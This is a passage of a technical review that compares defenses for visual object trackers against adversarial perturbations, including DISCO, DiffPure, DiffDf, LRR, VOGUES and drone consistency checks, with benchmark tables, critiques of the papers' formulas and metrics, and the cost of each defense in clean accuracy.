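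### Predicting each pixel from its surroundings

A trained network can try to remove the perturbation without blurring the picture. Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) built such a network for image classifiers in *DISCO*. They assume that natural images make up a tiny, structured part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and that attacked images lie just outside it. The defense moves an attacked image back into that part.

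Earlier defenses of this kind modeled whole images, which is difficult and takes large networks. Ho and Vasconcelos argue that this is unnecessary, because an attack too small to see does not change the overall structure of the picture. Knowing what small patches of natural images look like should be enough. Their network works in two stages:

1. An encoder with 15 residual blocks turns the image into a feature map with 64 numbers per pixel.
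2. For each output pixel, a small network takes the features of the nearest input pixel and its neighbors, a 3 by 3 square and so 576 numbers, together with the exact position of the output pixel and its size. It returns one color.

Ho and Vasconcelos attacked clean images, cut matching patches of 48 by 48 pixels from the clean and attacked versions, and trained the network to minimize the absolute difference between the predicted and clean colors. The network has only 1.6 million parameters, and 50,000 training pairs were enough. It can use much more of the image than the square of 3 by 3 pixels, because the encoder's layers make each feature depend on a much wider area.

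Chen and colleagues placed DISCO in front of their two SiamRPN++ trackers as a baseline for LRR. The table shows the ResNet-50 version's scores, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Attack | OTB100 precision (%) | UAV123 precision (%) | VOT2019 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, undefended | 91.4 | 79.5 | 0.277 |
| None, with DISCO | 86.0 | 79.1 | 0.249 |
| RTAA | 86.3 (91%) | 76.8 (93%) | 0.244 (83%) |
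| IoU Attack | 78.6 (17%) | 75.9 (60%) | 0.190 (30%) |
| CSA | 83.6 (82%) | 77.7 (95%) | 0.204 (61%) |
| SPARK | 85.7 (74%) | 76.0 (91%) | 0.248 (85%) |

DISCO recovered more than half of the performance lost to attacks in ten of the twelve comparisons, without any information about the tracker. Like resizing, it was weakest against IoU Attack. On OTB100, it averaged 83.6 over the four attacks, compared with 81.2 for shrinking frames to a scale of 0.4.

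Nearly all of that lead comes from RTAA. At a scale of 0.6, resizing did slightly better than DISCO under IoU Attack (79.0 against 78.6), CSA (86.0 against 83.6) and SPARK (87.8 against 85.7), and it lost almost the same amount on clean video. Under RTAA, DISCO scored 86.3 and resizing 69.0. On this benchmark, a trained network was therefore worth using over resizing only against the attack with the strongest perturbation. Nobody appears to have tested resizing on UAV123, where DISCO did best, so it is unclear whether the same would hold there.

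On the MobileNetV2 tracker, DISCO recovered 87 to 90% of the performance lost on OTB100 under RTAA, CSA and SPARK, and 41% under IoU Attack. It recovered less on VOT2019, from 5% under IoU Attack to 74% under SPARK. DISCO also lowered this tracker's clean EAO from 0.267 to 0.175, but the defended tracker scored higher under SPARK, at 0.208. An attack shouldn't help a tracker, so EAO differences of about 0.03 in this setup may be due to chance.

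Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained DISCO on tracking video or kept weights from image classification, which could have made it a weak baseline. DISCO was probably not at a serious disadvantage, though. Their own network, which they trained on attacked tracking frames, scored within 1.4 points of DISCO under each of the four attacks on OTB100 when they restricted it to a single frame. LRR's advantage over both DISCO and this single-frame version comes largely from its use of several frames and a text description.

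### Drowning the perturbation in noise

DISCO learns what attacked images look like, so it may do badly on perturbations unlike those in its training. Diffusion purification needs no attacked images for training. It adds enough random noise to the frame to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a network trained to denoise ordinary images.

The program can add the noise in one go. If x′ is the attacked frame, the noisy frame at level t is

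x_t = √ᾱ_t · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. A fixed schedule sets a small amount of noise β_t for each step. α_t is 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α's up to step t, which falls from almost 1 toward 0 as the noise takes over.

Removing the noise takes many steps, each of the form

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + √β_t · z

ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, and z is a little fresh noise, which the program leaves out in the last step. One step removes very little noise. In a widely used schedule, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. At step 50, the noisy frame contains 0.170 · ε, and the step subtracts 0.006 times the predicted noise, which is about 4% of the noise in the frame.

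The starting level t determines how much of the perturbation and the image survives the added noise. In this schedule, the noise has a typical size of 1.3 gray levels at t = 1, 5.5 at t = 10, 22 at t = 50 and 41 at t = 100. RTAA may change a pixel by up to 10 gray levels. If the noise is too weak, the network can restore the perturbation along with the image, but noise that is too strong also hides the target, so the network has to invent the target's details.

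### DiffPure in front of a tracker

Chen and colleagues tried DiffPure, a diffusion defense that Nie and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2022. They kept its default settings except for the number of steps and tested it on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The table shows precision on OTB100 in percent.

| Steps | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 |
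| 1 | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 88.1 | 53.7 | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| 50 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

DiffPure recovered 82 to 84% of the loss under CSA but only 33 to 37% under RTAA. Going from one step to fifty added 1.9 points under RTAA but took 3.4 seconds per frame.

A single step had a surprisingly large effect. If one step means noise of about 1.3 gray levels, it cannot hide a perturbation of 10, so something else in the pipeline must have weakened the attack. The denoising network may smooth the image slightly even at the lowest noise level. The pipeline may also have resized the crop, because the search region measures 255 by 255 pixels and Chen and colleagues describe DiffPure as working on 256 by 256 images. Stretching by one pixel and back is a very mild blur, but the mildest resize in their other test raised precision to 49.3 under RTAA, close to DiffPure's 52.3. Running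 the pipeline with the denoising network switched off would show how much the resizing contributes.

One possible explanation for the small gain from further steps is that RTAA's perturbation may contain broad patterns as well as fine ones, which would also explain why resizing needed a scale of 0.3 to remove most of it. Random noise hides broad patterns poorly. At t = 50, the average of the noise over a block of 8 by 8 pixels is only about 2.7 gray levels, so a perturbation that shifts the whole block by 10 in the same direction remains easy to see, and the network treats it as part of the picture.

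The other explanation is that the number of steps did not change the amount of noise. A program can add a fixed amount and then remove it in one step or in fifty, in which case extra steps only make the removal more precise. The clean scores fit this explanation better, because they rose slightly, from 87.9 to 88.2, whereas seventeen times as much noise should have blurred some targets beyond recognition. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept the amount of noise fixed.

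They considered DiffPure's default of 100 steps too slow for tracking, so DiffPure remains untested on trackers at its intended setting. Its weak result against RTAA therefore doesn't show that diffusion is a weak defense in general.

### How DiffDf trains its diffusion model

*Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, *Information Fusion*, 2025) introduced DiffDf, a diffusion defense built specifically for trackers. Xu and colleagues present it as the first use of diffusion models to defend trackers, though the DiffPure tests came earlier. DiffDf cleans the template, the search region or both, without changing the tracker.

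Unlike DiffPure, DiffDf trains on attacked images. Xu and colleagues took every tenth frame from GOT-10k, a dataset of more than 10,000 videos with over 500 kinds of object. They cut a template from the first frame of each video and search regions around the true box of the previous frame. They then attacked these crops with CSA and IoU Attack and paired each result with its clean original, which gave 50,000 pairs.

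The denoising network is a U-Net that works on crops resized to 256 by 256 pixels. Its encoder halves the resolution four times while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512, and its decoder reverses this. The network also adds a vector encoding the current noise level to its features, so that one network can handle both heavy and light noise. Training took about 13 hours on one consumer graphics card.

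The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. In the formulas, x is the clean image and x̃ is the network's cleaned version of the attacked image x′.

- The **noise loss**, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², compares the noise that the program added with the noise that the network predicted. It is the standard loss for training diffusion models.
- The **pixel loss**, with weight 1, should keep texture and outlines. Its formula is ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_t‖², where ε_t is again the added noise.
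- The **semantic loss**, with weight 5, is ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖², where φ stands for the features in a middle layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify images. It resembles the loss that Liao and colleagues used for classifiers.
- The **structural loss**, with weight 10, is 1 − SSIM(x̃, x). SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in windows of 11 by 11 pixels and equals 1 for identical images.

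### Which loss term removes the perturbation

Xu and colleagues describe the pixel loss as the distance between the cleaned and the clean image, but its formula contains neither image. The formula is the same as the noise loss except for the order of the two terms, so using both losses counts the noise loss twice.

The noise loss cannot by itself make the network remove a perturbation. DiffDf adds the noise to the attacked image, so a network that predicted this noise perfectly would recover the attacked image:

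(x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t = x′

For example, if an attack raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.54, about 5 gray levels on the 0 to 255 scale, then with ᾱ_t = 0.9 and ε = 1 the noisy value is 0.949 · 0.54 + 0.316 · 1 = 0.828. Subtracting the noise and dividing by 0.949 gives 0.54 again, so a model with zero loss would preserve the perturbation exactly.

Real networks don't predict the noise perfectly. When the noise is heavy, it hides the perturbation, and the network has to rely on what its training images usually look like. DiffPure removes perturbations this way, but its network was trained on clean images, whereas DiffDf's noise loss uses attacked ones and may even teach the network to reproduce common attack patterns. In theory, DiffDf's removal of the perturbation has to come from the semantic and structural losses, because only they compare the output with the clean image.

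The experiment on the loss terms does not support this. Xu and colleagues trained versions of DiffDf with different loss terms and tested them on VOT2018 while CSA attacked the search region. Without a defense, EAO was 0.374 on clean video and 0.090 under attack.

| Loss terms besides the noise loss | EAO under attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.302 | 75% |
| Pixel and semantic | 0.318 | 80% |
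| Pixel and structural | 0.320 | 81% |
| All three | 0.332 | 85% |

If the formulas are right, the network in the first row was trained without clean images as targets, and it still recovered three quarters of the loss. The two terms that compare with the clean image added only 0.030.

Either the published formula for the pixel loss is a mistake or CSA is very easy to remove. If the formula is a mistake, the code compares cleaned pixels with clean ones, as the text describes, and the first row is ordinary supervised cleaning. Other tests give some support to the second explanation. Without any training on attacked images, one step of DiffPure recovered 82% of the precision lost to CSA, and plain shrinking recovered 88%. Adding noise and smoothing it away may be enough to destroy CSA's pattern whatever the loss. Training the same network on clean images with only the noise loss would help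 to distinguish the two explanations. Both suggest that the combination of three losses, which Xu and colleagues present as a main contribution, matters less than the basic procedure.

### DiffDf's results under CSA

The tests below use SiamRPN++ under CSA. Each cell shows the attacked score, the defended score and the recovered share. On clean video, the undefended tracker scores 0.374 on VOT2018, 0.697 on OTB100 (OTB2015 in the paper) and 0.496 on LaSOT.

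| Input attacked | VOT2018 EAO | OTB100 success | LaSOT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.123 → 0.341 (87%) | 0.527 → 0.665 (81%) | 0.393 → 0.492 (96%) |
| Search region | 0.090 → 0.332 (85%) | 0.346 → 0.658 (89%) | 0.180 → 0.484 (96%) |
| Both | 0.073 → 0.305 (77%) | 0.322 → 0.656 (89%) | 0.168 → 0.466 (91%) |

On VOT2018, SiamRPN++ lost its target 59 times on clean video and 311 times when CSA attacked the search region. DiffDf reduced the losses under attack to 63. AADN was tested against attacks of almost the same strength, and it did about as well as DiffDf on OTB100 and LaSOT when CSA perturbed only the template. When CSA attacked the search region, DiffDf did much better, scoring 0.484 on LaSOT to AADN's 0.359.

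But DiffDf, unlike AADN, was trained on CSA. It processed perturbations from CSA's generator thousands of times, so its lead may be due more to training on that attack than to a better design. The ResNet-50 tracker fine-tuned on CSA examples likewise gained far more against CSA than against other attacks.

The text and the results table give different figures for CSA on the search region of VOT2018. In the text, the attack raises the number of lost targets from 59 to 443 and lowers EAO to 0.073, while the table lists 311 and 0.090. The 0.073 belongs to the attack on both inputs, and 443 doesn't match any row. In the comparison with simple filters, the text also gives the search-region figures for an attack on the template. Neither error changes the conclusion, since the recovered share is 85% with the table's EAO and 86% with the text's.

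Xu and colleagues' "recovery rate" is more misleading. It divides the defended score by the clean score, so it is well above zero even without a defense. An undefended tracker that scored 0.393 on LaSOT under a template attack would already have "recovered" 79%.

On VOT2018, Xu and colleagues also compared DiffDf with Gaussian and median filters under the template attack. The filters reached an EAO of 0.195 and 0.182, shares of 29% and 24%, against 87% for DiffDf. Xu and colleagues don't give the filters' size or strength, and light filtering would do little, as was the case with JPEG at quality 98. Comparing DiffDf with resizing at several scales would have been a harder test.

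For some kinds of scene, the tracker defended by DiffDf did better under attack than the original tracker did on clean video. On frames with motion change, it scored 0.453, which is 31% higher. Xu and colleagues suggest that denoising can correct flaws in the tracker itself. They don't report DiffDf's scores on clean video, which would show directly whether the network improves tracking without an attack. VOT2018 has only 60 videos, so one or two lucky restarts could also account for a gain in one category.

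### Other trackers, unseen attacks and the number of steps

DiffDf was trained without any tracker's loss, so it should transfer to other trackers more easily than AADN. Xu and colleagues tested this on LaSOT with CSA attacking the search region. DiffDf raised success from 0.400 to 0.451 for DaSiamRPN and from 0.492 to 0.541 for DiMP. Yan and colleagues measured the same score for DiMP under this attack, and a clean score of 0.559. If that clean score applies here, DiffDf recovered about 73% of the success DiMP lost to the attack. AADN's gains on other trackers were smaller, though they were measured under a different attack. The attack in DiffDf's test was again one from its training set, and it is weak against trackers other than SiamRPN++.

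The paper does not test DiffDf on any attack absent from its training data. That data included both CSA and IoU Attack, and the paper reports scores only for CSA. RTAA is the obvious missing test, because DiffPure and mild resizing both worked well against CSA and poorly against RTAA. For classifiers, researchers have also built attacks on diffusion purification that account for the noise and the denoising, which is a harder test than an unseen attack.

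Xu and colleagues promise a study of how the number of diffusion steps affects the results, but none of their experiments varies it, and they don't give the number they used. The attacked tracker ran at 39.1 frames per second without DiffDf and 34.0 with it, so DiffDf added less than 4 milliseconds per frame. Each additional step of DiffPure took about 66 milliseconds, though on different hardware and with a different network. Unless DiffDf's network is extremely fast, the method can only have used a few steps, perhaps only one, which would make it closer to a U-Net filter like AADN than to the gradual denoising that the paper describes.

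## Using earlier frames to clean the current one

Resizing, DISCO and the diffusion defenses process each frame separately. But in video, a pixel usually resembles both its neighbors in the same frame and the pixels that showed the same part of the scene a moment earlier. If an attack has changed the pixel, these other pixels can help restore it.

A defense can use this consistency to rebuild the current frame before the tracker processes it, as LRR does. Or it can leave the frame unchanged and check whether the tracker's prediction fits the target's past motion or appearance. Most such checks come from security research on self-driving cars and drones.

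### What averaging over frames can remove

The simplest way to use earlier frames is to average them with the current one. Suppose nothing in the scene moves and an attacker adds noise with a typical size of 8 gray levels to each of five frames. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, averaging shrinks it to 8/√5, or about 3.6. If the noise is identical in every frame, it stays at 8. If the noise has correlation ρ between any two frames, averaging reduces it to 8·√((1 + 4ρ)/5), which is about 6.2 at ρ = 0.5.

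An attacker who expects averaging would therefore repeat the same perturbation. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) describes such an attack. A network computes one perturbation from the template in 8 milliseconds, and the attacker uses it on every frame. RTAA and SPARK instead build each perturbation on the one from the previous frame, so their perturbations in neighboring frames are probably similar. The run-time defense of Jia and colleagues also carries over its last correction from frame to frame, but not the content of the earlier picture.

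Movement causes a different problem. If the target moves 10 pixels per frame, averaging five frames smears its edges over 40 pixels.

LRR is a trained network rather than a plain average. It processes the features of five frames together and can learn how much weight to give each. It can also learn to recognize a perturbation by its texture, even if the pattern is the same in all five frames. The calculation above therefore shows what earlier frames can contribute without such learning, and does not predict LRR's scores.

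### How LRR rebuilds a frame

LRR has two parts. The first, called STIR (spatial-temporal implicit representation), extends the idea behind DISCO from one image to a short video. It is a function that takes a position in the video, given by two spatial coordinates and a time, and returns a color. The position may lie between pixels or between frames. In its direct form, the function is

V̂(p) = Σ_q ω_q · f(z_q, dist(p, q))

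Here p is the requested position and q runs over the neighboring pixels in all the frames. An encoder network computes the features z_q, and a small network f computes a color from z_q and the distance between p and q. The weights ω_q depend on where p lies relative to each neighbor.

With K by K neighbors in each of N frames, this takes N·K² evaluations of f for every pixel. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by splitting the work:

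1. In the spatial step, a network takes the features at one neighboring position from all N frames at once and returns N colors, one per frame. Repeating this for the K² positions and adding up the weighted results gives one color estimate for each frame.
2. In the temporal step, a second network takes these N colors and their distances in time from the requested moment, and combines them into the final color.

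This takes K² + N evaluations per pixel. With K = 3 and N = 5, the number falls from 45 to 14, or from 2.9 million to 0.9 million for a search region of 255 by 255 pixels. Computing time falls by less, because the network in the spatial step processes five frames' features in each evaluation.

STIR does not align the frames before combining them. The spatial step joins features from the same position in each frame, although the target or the background may have moved in between. If STIR keeps the earlier search regions, a well-tracked target stays near the center of each while the background shifts. If it crops the earlier frames at the current search region's position, a still background stays aligned and the target shifts. Chen and colleagues don't specify which. Each encoder feature covers an area wider than one pixel, so small shifts probably matter little, but the formulas don't correct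 large ones.

### How the text label enters

LResampleNet, the second part of LRR, slightly shifts the position at which STIR computes each pixel's color. Without it, STIR would compute colors at the whole-number pixel positions of the current frame. If LResampleNet gives the pixel at (100, 60) an offset of (−0.3, 0.4), that pixel gets the color that STIR returns for (99.7, 60.4). The network also outputs an offset in time.

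The offsets depend on the pixel's features and on a text label for the target. The program chooses the label with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. It picks the category name closest to the template from a list that users can change to suit their application. LResampleNet receives CLIP's numbers for the label along with each pixel's features.

Chen and colleagues use text because they want the rebuilt frame to keep the meaning of the template. They argue that comparing deep features would not achieve this, because these features don't correspond exactly to meaning and an attacker can distort them. Their training loss, however, is only the average absolute difference between the rebuilt and clean pixels. It doesn't measure whether the frame matches the label, so the label can help only as far as knowing the target's category helps predict colors.

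CLIP gets the label from the template, so an attacker might also be able to change the label by perturbing the template. Chen and colleagues did not test this, since their versions of the four attacks perturb the incoming frames or search regions.

### Training and results under four attacks

Chen and colleagues built their training examples from two video datasets and one set of still images, which they shifted at random to imitate video. For each example, they took five consecutive frames and cut a template from another frame. They perturbed the five frames with FGSM, using the gradient of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, and trained LRR to restore the clean version of the current frame. They made about 490,000 examples for training and 20,000 for validation. They trained STIR and LResampleNet separately because joint training rarely gave good results for both.

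LRR was not trained on any of the four attacks used in the tests, so its results are better evidence of general protection than DiffDf's results under CSA, an attack DiffDf was trained on. The table shows LRR's scores on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Attack | OTB100 precision (%) | UAV123 precision (%) | VOT2019 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, undefended | 91.4 | 79.5 | 0.277 |
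| None, with LRR | 87.8 | 79.3 | 0.262 |
| RTAA | 86.9 (92%) | 77.7 (95%) | 0.255 (89%) |
| IoU Attack | 85.3 (61%) | 78.6 (90%) | 0.217 (52%) |
| CSA | 89.4 (95%) | 81.8 (107%) | 0.237 (79%) |
| SPARK | 89.3 (90%) | 79.3 (99%) | 0.269 (96%) |

LRR recovered more of the lost score than DISCO in all twelve comparisons. It recovered more than half in every comparison and at least 89% in nine of them. The largest improvements over DISCO came under IoU Attack, where LRR recovered 61% on OTB100 and 52% on VOT2019, compared with 17% and 30% for DISCO.

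The results with MobileNetV2 were similar on OTB100, where LRR recovered between 81% and nearly all of the lost precision. They varied more on VOT2019, where LRR recovered 70% or more under three attacks but only 29% under IoU Attack.

On OTB100, the ResNet-50 tracker with LRR scored higher under CSA and SPARK than on clean video, possibly because LRR, which was trained to remove perturbations, makes unnecessary changes to clean frames. This pattern did not hold under CSA on VOT2019, so chance may also play a part.

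The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of around 90% on UAV123. This figure matches the average relative gain over the attacked score across eight combinations of attack and tracker, not the share of the lost score that the defense recovered. The average includes a gain of 251% for SPARK on MobileNetV2, which is so large because the undefended score was only 22.5.

### How much the earlier frames contribute

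Chen and colleagues also trained versions of STIR on one to five frames and tested LRR without its text input. The table shows OTB100 precision for the ResNet-50 tracker.

| Version | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| STIR, one frame | 86.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| STIR, three frames | 87.1 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
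| STIR, five frames | 88.1 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| Five frames, resampling without text | 88.1 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Full LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Most of LRR's precision gain comes from rebuilding the current frame from its own pixels. Under RTAA, the one-frame version raised precision by 52.2 points, or 96% of LRR's full gain, and four more frames added one point. The one-frame version achieved 84% of the full gain under CSA and 81% under SPARK.

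IoU Attack is the exception. Using one frame regained only 2.8 of the 15.5 lost points, while using five regained 8.1. The attack builds its perturbation from random noise, so a network that learned to clean FGSM patterns may not recognize it from a single frame. Earlier frames help with any noise pattern, as long as the noise changes over time. It is unclear how much IoU Attack's noise changes, because Chen and colleagues describe the attack as carrying noise over from frame to frame.

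Extra frames also improve tracking on video that has not been attacked. On VOT2019, going from one frame to five raised EAO by 0.031 on clean video and by 0.007 to 0.023 under the four attacks. Rebuilding a frame from its own pixels loses detail, and the earlier frames probably help restore some of it.

The comparison with resizing also limits how much of the improvement can be credited to the earlier frames. Shrinking each frame to 0.6 scale and enlarging it again gave 86.0 under CSA and 87.8 under SPARK, practically the same as the five-frame version without text. STIR was clearly better than resizing under RTAA (85.9 against 69.0) and IoU Attack (84.0 against 79.0), and lost less precision on clean video.

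Resampling without text added at most 0.4 points to the five-frame version. Including the text added another 0.8 to 3.4 points, with the largest gain under CSA. On the other two benchmarks, the text had a smaller effect that was not always positive. On VOT2019, it lowered EAO under IoU Attack from 0.219 to 0.217.

Chen and colleagues tested the text's effect by removing it, which also takes away an input to the network. Using a wrong label, such as "dog" for a car, would have been a better test of whether the meaning matters. Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test with SFPT by replacing the text with learned numbers that carried no description.

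### Other videos and a transformer tracker

Chen and colleagues ran the same ResNet-50 tracker on four more test sets. TrackingNet has 511 varied videos, and NFS240 contains the NFS30 videos at 240 frames per second. The table gives the tracker's precision without attack or defense, and the share of the lost precision that LRR recovered.

| Test set | Clean precision (%) | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
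|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSOT | 48.8 | 91% | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| NFS30 | 59.9 | 91% | 75% | 95% | 97% |
| NFS240 | 71.2 | 95% | 42% | 98% | 99% |
| TrackingNet | 69.4 | 93% | 53% | 90% | 64% |

The 42% on NFS240 matters less because IoU Attack lowered the score by only 5.9 points there. The 64% under SPARK on TrackingNet is a more serious weakness because LRR left the tracker 14 points below its clean score. The MobileNetV2 tracker also did much worse there than under the other attacks.

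Comparing NFS30 with NFS240 could have directly tested how useful earlier frames are. At 240 frames per second, the previous frame is only about 4 milliseconds old, so it should resemble the current one much more closely than at 30. Under attack, LRR's scores were slightly closer to the clean undefended score on NFS240 (0.6 to 3.4 points below it) than on NFS30 (0.6 to 4.4 points below it). But the tracker also does better at the higher frame rate without LRR, and Chen and colleagues did not run the one-frame version on either set, so the cause is unclear.

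LRR was also adapted to ToMP-50 and tested against RTAA. Under attack, it raised the tracker's precision from 61.8 to 90.0 on OTB100 (90.1 on clean video) and from 58.5 to 88.0 on UAV123 (88.2 on clean video). On VOT2019, it raised EAO from 0.337 to 0.552 (0.556 on clean video). LRR therefore recovered at least 98% of the performance lost to the attack on each benchmark.

LRR transferred much better than AADN, although the two tests used different attacks. AADN was trained on the loss of one particular tracker, whereas LRR was trained to reproduce clean pixels, which suit any tracker. Chen and colleagues don't say how they adapted LRR to ToMP-50, and they tested it only against RTAA. On SiamRPN++, defending against RTAA depended least on extra frames and text, so the result is mainly evidence that spatial cleaning transfers.

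### Checking a prediction against past motion

A motion check leaves the frame unchanged and tests whether the new box is plausible given the earlier ones. The simplest version compares the new box with the previous one. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to save time, so that LRR can skip about a quarter of the frames.

An attacker can pass such a check by moving the box slowly. If the program accepts any box that overlaps the previous one by at least 85%, an attacker can push the box of a target 100 pixels wide sideways by 8 pixels per frame. After 13 frames, less than half a second of video, the box no longer touches the target, even though every step passed the check. A Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from past positions and speeds, is harder to fool with sudden jumps. But it is also vulnerable to slow drift, because the false motion becomes part of the history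 it relies on.

Forward-backward tracking would follow the predicted box backward through the video and check whether it returned to the box that the user drew in the first frame, which is an older and more reliable reference. A box that had slid onto the background would probably end up elsewhere. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the security papers below tested this as a defense. An attacker might be able to perturb the stored frames so that the backward track returned to the right place.

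### Checking that the target's parts are where they should be

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, check the tracker against the current image. Their system looks for the parts of the target, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers, and raises an alarm if they are not where the tracker's box is. It works as follows:

1. The program isolates each person or vehicle in the frame.
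2. A pose network finds the visible parts of each one.
3. The program draws a box around the parts and compares it with the boxes from the detector and tracker. Every tracked object must match one set of parts, with an overlap of at least 0.5, and every set of parts must match a tracked object.
4. An LSTM, a network for sequences, checks whether the parts move plausibly over several frames. This makes it harder for an attacker to move the detected parts along with the box.

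The comparison in step 3 doesn't depend on the previous box, so it eventually catches even slow drift. If the box around the parts matches the true box exactly, requiring an overlap of 0.5 allows a sideways error of only 33 pixels for a target 100 pixels wide. Pushes of 40 pixels per frame, as in the earlier example, would trigger the alarm in the first attacked frame, while pushes of 8 pixels would trigger it after the fifth.

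Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES with the YOLOv3 detector and DaSiamRPN, using 197 driving videos and 19,562 still images of people. VOGUES detected 99.49% of the digital attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles. The rates were the same for all four kinds of attack, including cooling-shrinking, because the attacks did not disturb the pose network, so they mostly measure how reliably that network finds people and cars. The attack that moved the tracker's box shifted it by 200 pixels, which is much easier to notice than a small error.

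VOGUES detected the attack in 95 of 101 videos of real scenes that had been successfully attacked with a projector. It missed three of the 33 attacks that moved a vehicle's box and three of the 36 that made the detector mistake a vehicle for something else, but none of the 32 attacks on pedestrians.

The false alarm rate was 1.78% in driving scenes and 2.98% in surveillance scenes. The abstract gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be their average because it is higher than both. If the surveillance rate applies to individual images, a system running at 30 frames per second would raise almost one false alarm per second, unless it needed several detections in a row to trigger an alarm.

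A check such as VOGUES leaves clean frames unchanged. Muller and colleagues object that the run-time defense of Jia and colleagues assumes the tracker is always under attack, and can itself pull the tracker off the target when there is no attack. However, VOGUES works only for objects with known parts, whereas a single-object tracker should follow anything the user marks.

Muller and colleagues also tried attacks designed to fool the tracker and VOGUES together. On digital video, these attacks had to change each pixel by an average of 127 gray levels, which is 49.9% of the full range and plainly visible. The paper also describes these perturbations as 49.9% stronger than ordinary ones, while its abstract describes them as 30 times as strong as those in earlier work on tracking attacks. The 49.9% is probably a share of the pixel range, mistakenly presented as a relative increase.

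### Consistency checks on a drone that follows a person

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) later tested several checks placed in front of single-object trackers and obtained worse results. Its attack uses an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker's box shrink. A drone following a person treats a smaller box as greater distance and flies closer, where the person can catch it with a net gun or make it crash. LRR removes small pixel changes, but the umbrella's pattern can change its part of the image by any amount.

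They tested three checks on SiamRPN with three different feature networks and on MixFormer, a transformer tracker. PercepGuard, originally a defense for object detectors, feeds the last ten boxes to an LSTM that predicts the object's class from their shape and motion, and raises an alarm if the prediction is not "pedestrian". They adapted VOGUES's matching to a single target by comparing the tracker's box only with the detected object that overlaps it most, and trained a new LSTM because the original was not public. The table shows the average alarm rates over the four trackers.

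| Check | No umbrella | Harmless umbrella | Attack that ignores the check | Attack designed to evade the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard missed about two fifths of the attacks that didn't try to evade it. It missed nearly all of the rest once the attack kept the box in the shape of a standing person. VOGUES did better, but it raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the evasive attack, because an umbrella hides much of the body and the pose network can't find the parts it needs. VOGUES raises an alarm when one of its scores falls below a threshold, so lowering the thresholds until ordinary umbrellas passed would also let through many of the attacks.

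The third check, VisionGuard, monitors the drone instead of the image. It predicts the drone's velocity from its recent movements and raises an alarm when the actual velocity differs too much. In a simulator, it failed to detect the attack at any threshold Xie, Fakih and colleagues tried, including some at which normal tracking triggered false alarms. They attribute this to the single-object tracker's smooth output, which keeps the drone's flight smooth even when the box is wrong. The test used only one attacked sequence and one normal sequence of about 130 frames each, so it provides little evidence of how often VisionGuard would fail in general.

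Their overview of existing checks lists five, all built for object detectors or multi-object trackers. An alarm does not correct the tracker's wrong box, so a detection rate is not comparable with the share of lost performance that a cleaner recovers. Running a cleaner such as LRR only after an alarm would leave most clean frames unchanged, but an attack that evaded the alarm would also evade the cleaning.

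## What the defenses cost in clean accuracy and speed

Defenders rarely know which frames an attacker has changed, so they run a cleaning step on every frame or permanently retrain the tracker. As a result, the defense lowers accuracy on unattacked video and usually slows tracking.

### Clean accuracy on a single tracker

Chen and colleagues ran most of the defenses on the same tracker, SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The table gives its precision on clean OTB100 video. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives the break-even point, which is the share of video that would have to be under attack before the defense raised the tracker's precision on average. For a defense that loses C points on clean video and gains G points under attack, that share is C/(C + G). LRR loses 3.6 points and gains 31.3 on average over the four attacks, so it breaks even at 3.6/34.9, or 10%.

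| Defense | Clean precision (%) | Change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | | |
| Fine-tuning on FGSM examples | 85.1 | −6.3 | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on PGD examples | 81.8 | −9.6 | 61% |
| Run-time defense (2020) | 72.0 | −19.4 | never |
| Resizing, scale 0.9 | 86.5 | −4.9 | 25% |
| Resizing, scale 0.6 | 85.4 | −6.0 | 20% |
| Resizing, scale 0.3 | 82.7 | −8.7 | 26% |
| JPEG, quality 98 | 90.8 | −0.6 | 20% |
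| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.1 | −1.3 | 8% |
| DISCO | 86.0 | −5.4 | 17% |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 87.9 | −3.5 | no SPARK test |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 88.2 | −3.2 | no SPARK test |
| LRR | 87.8 | −3.6 | 10% |

JPEG at quality 90 has the lowest break-even point because it lowers clean accuracy so little, although it protects the tracker far less well than LRR. The run-time defense never breaks even because it did not raise the average score under attack. These gains were mostly measured against attacks that did not account for the defense, so the break-even points would be higher against an attacker who knew about it.

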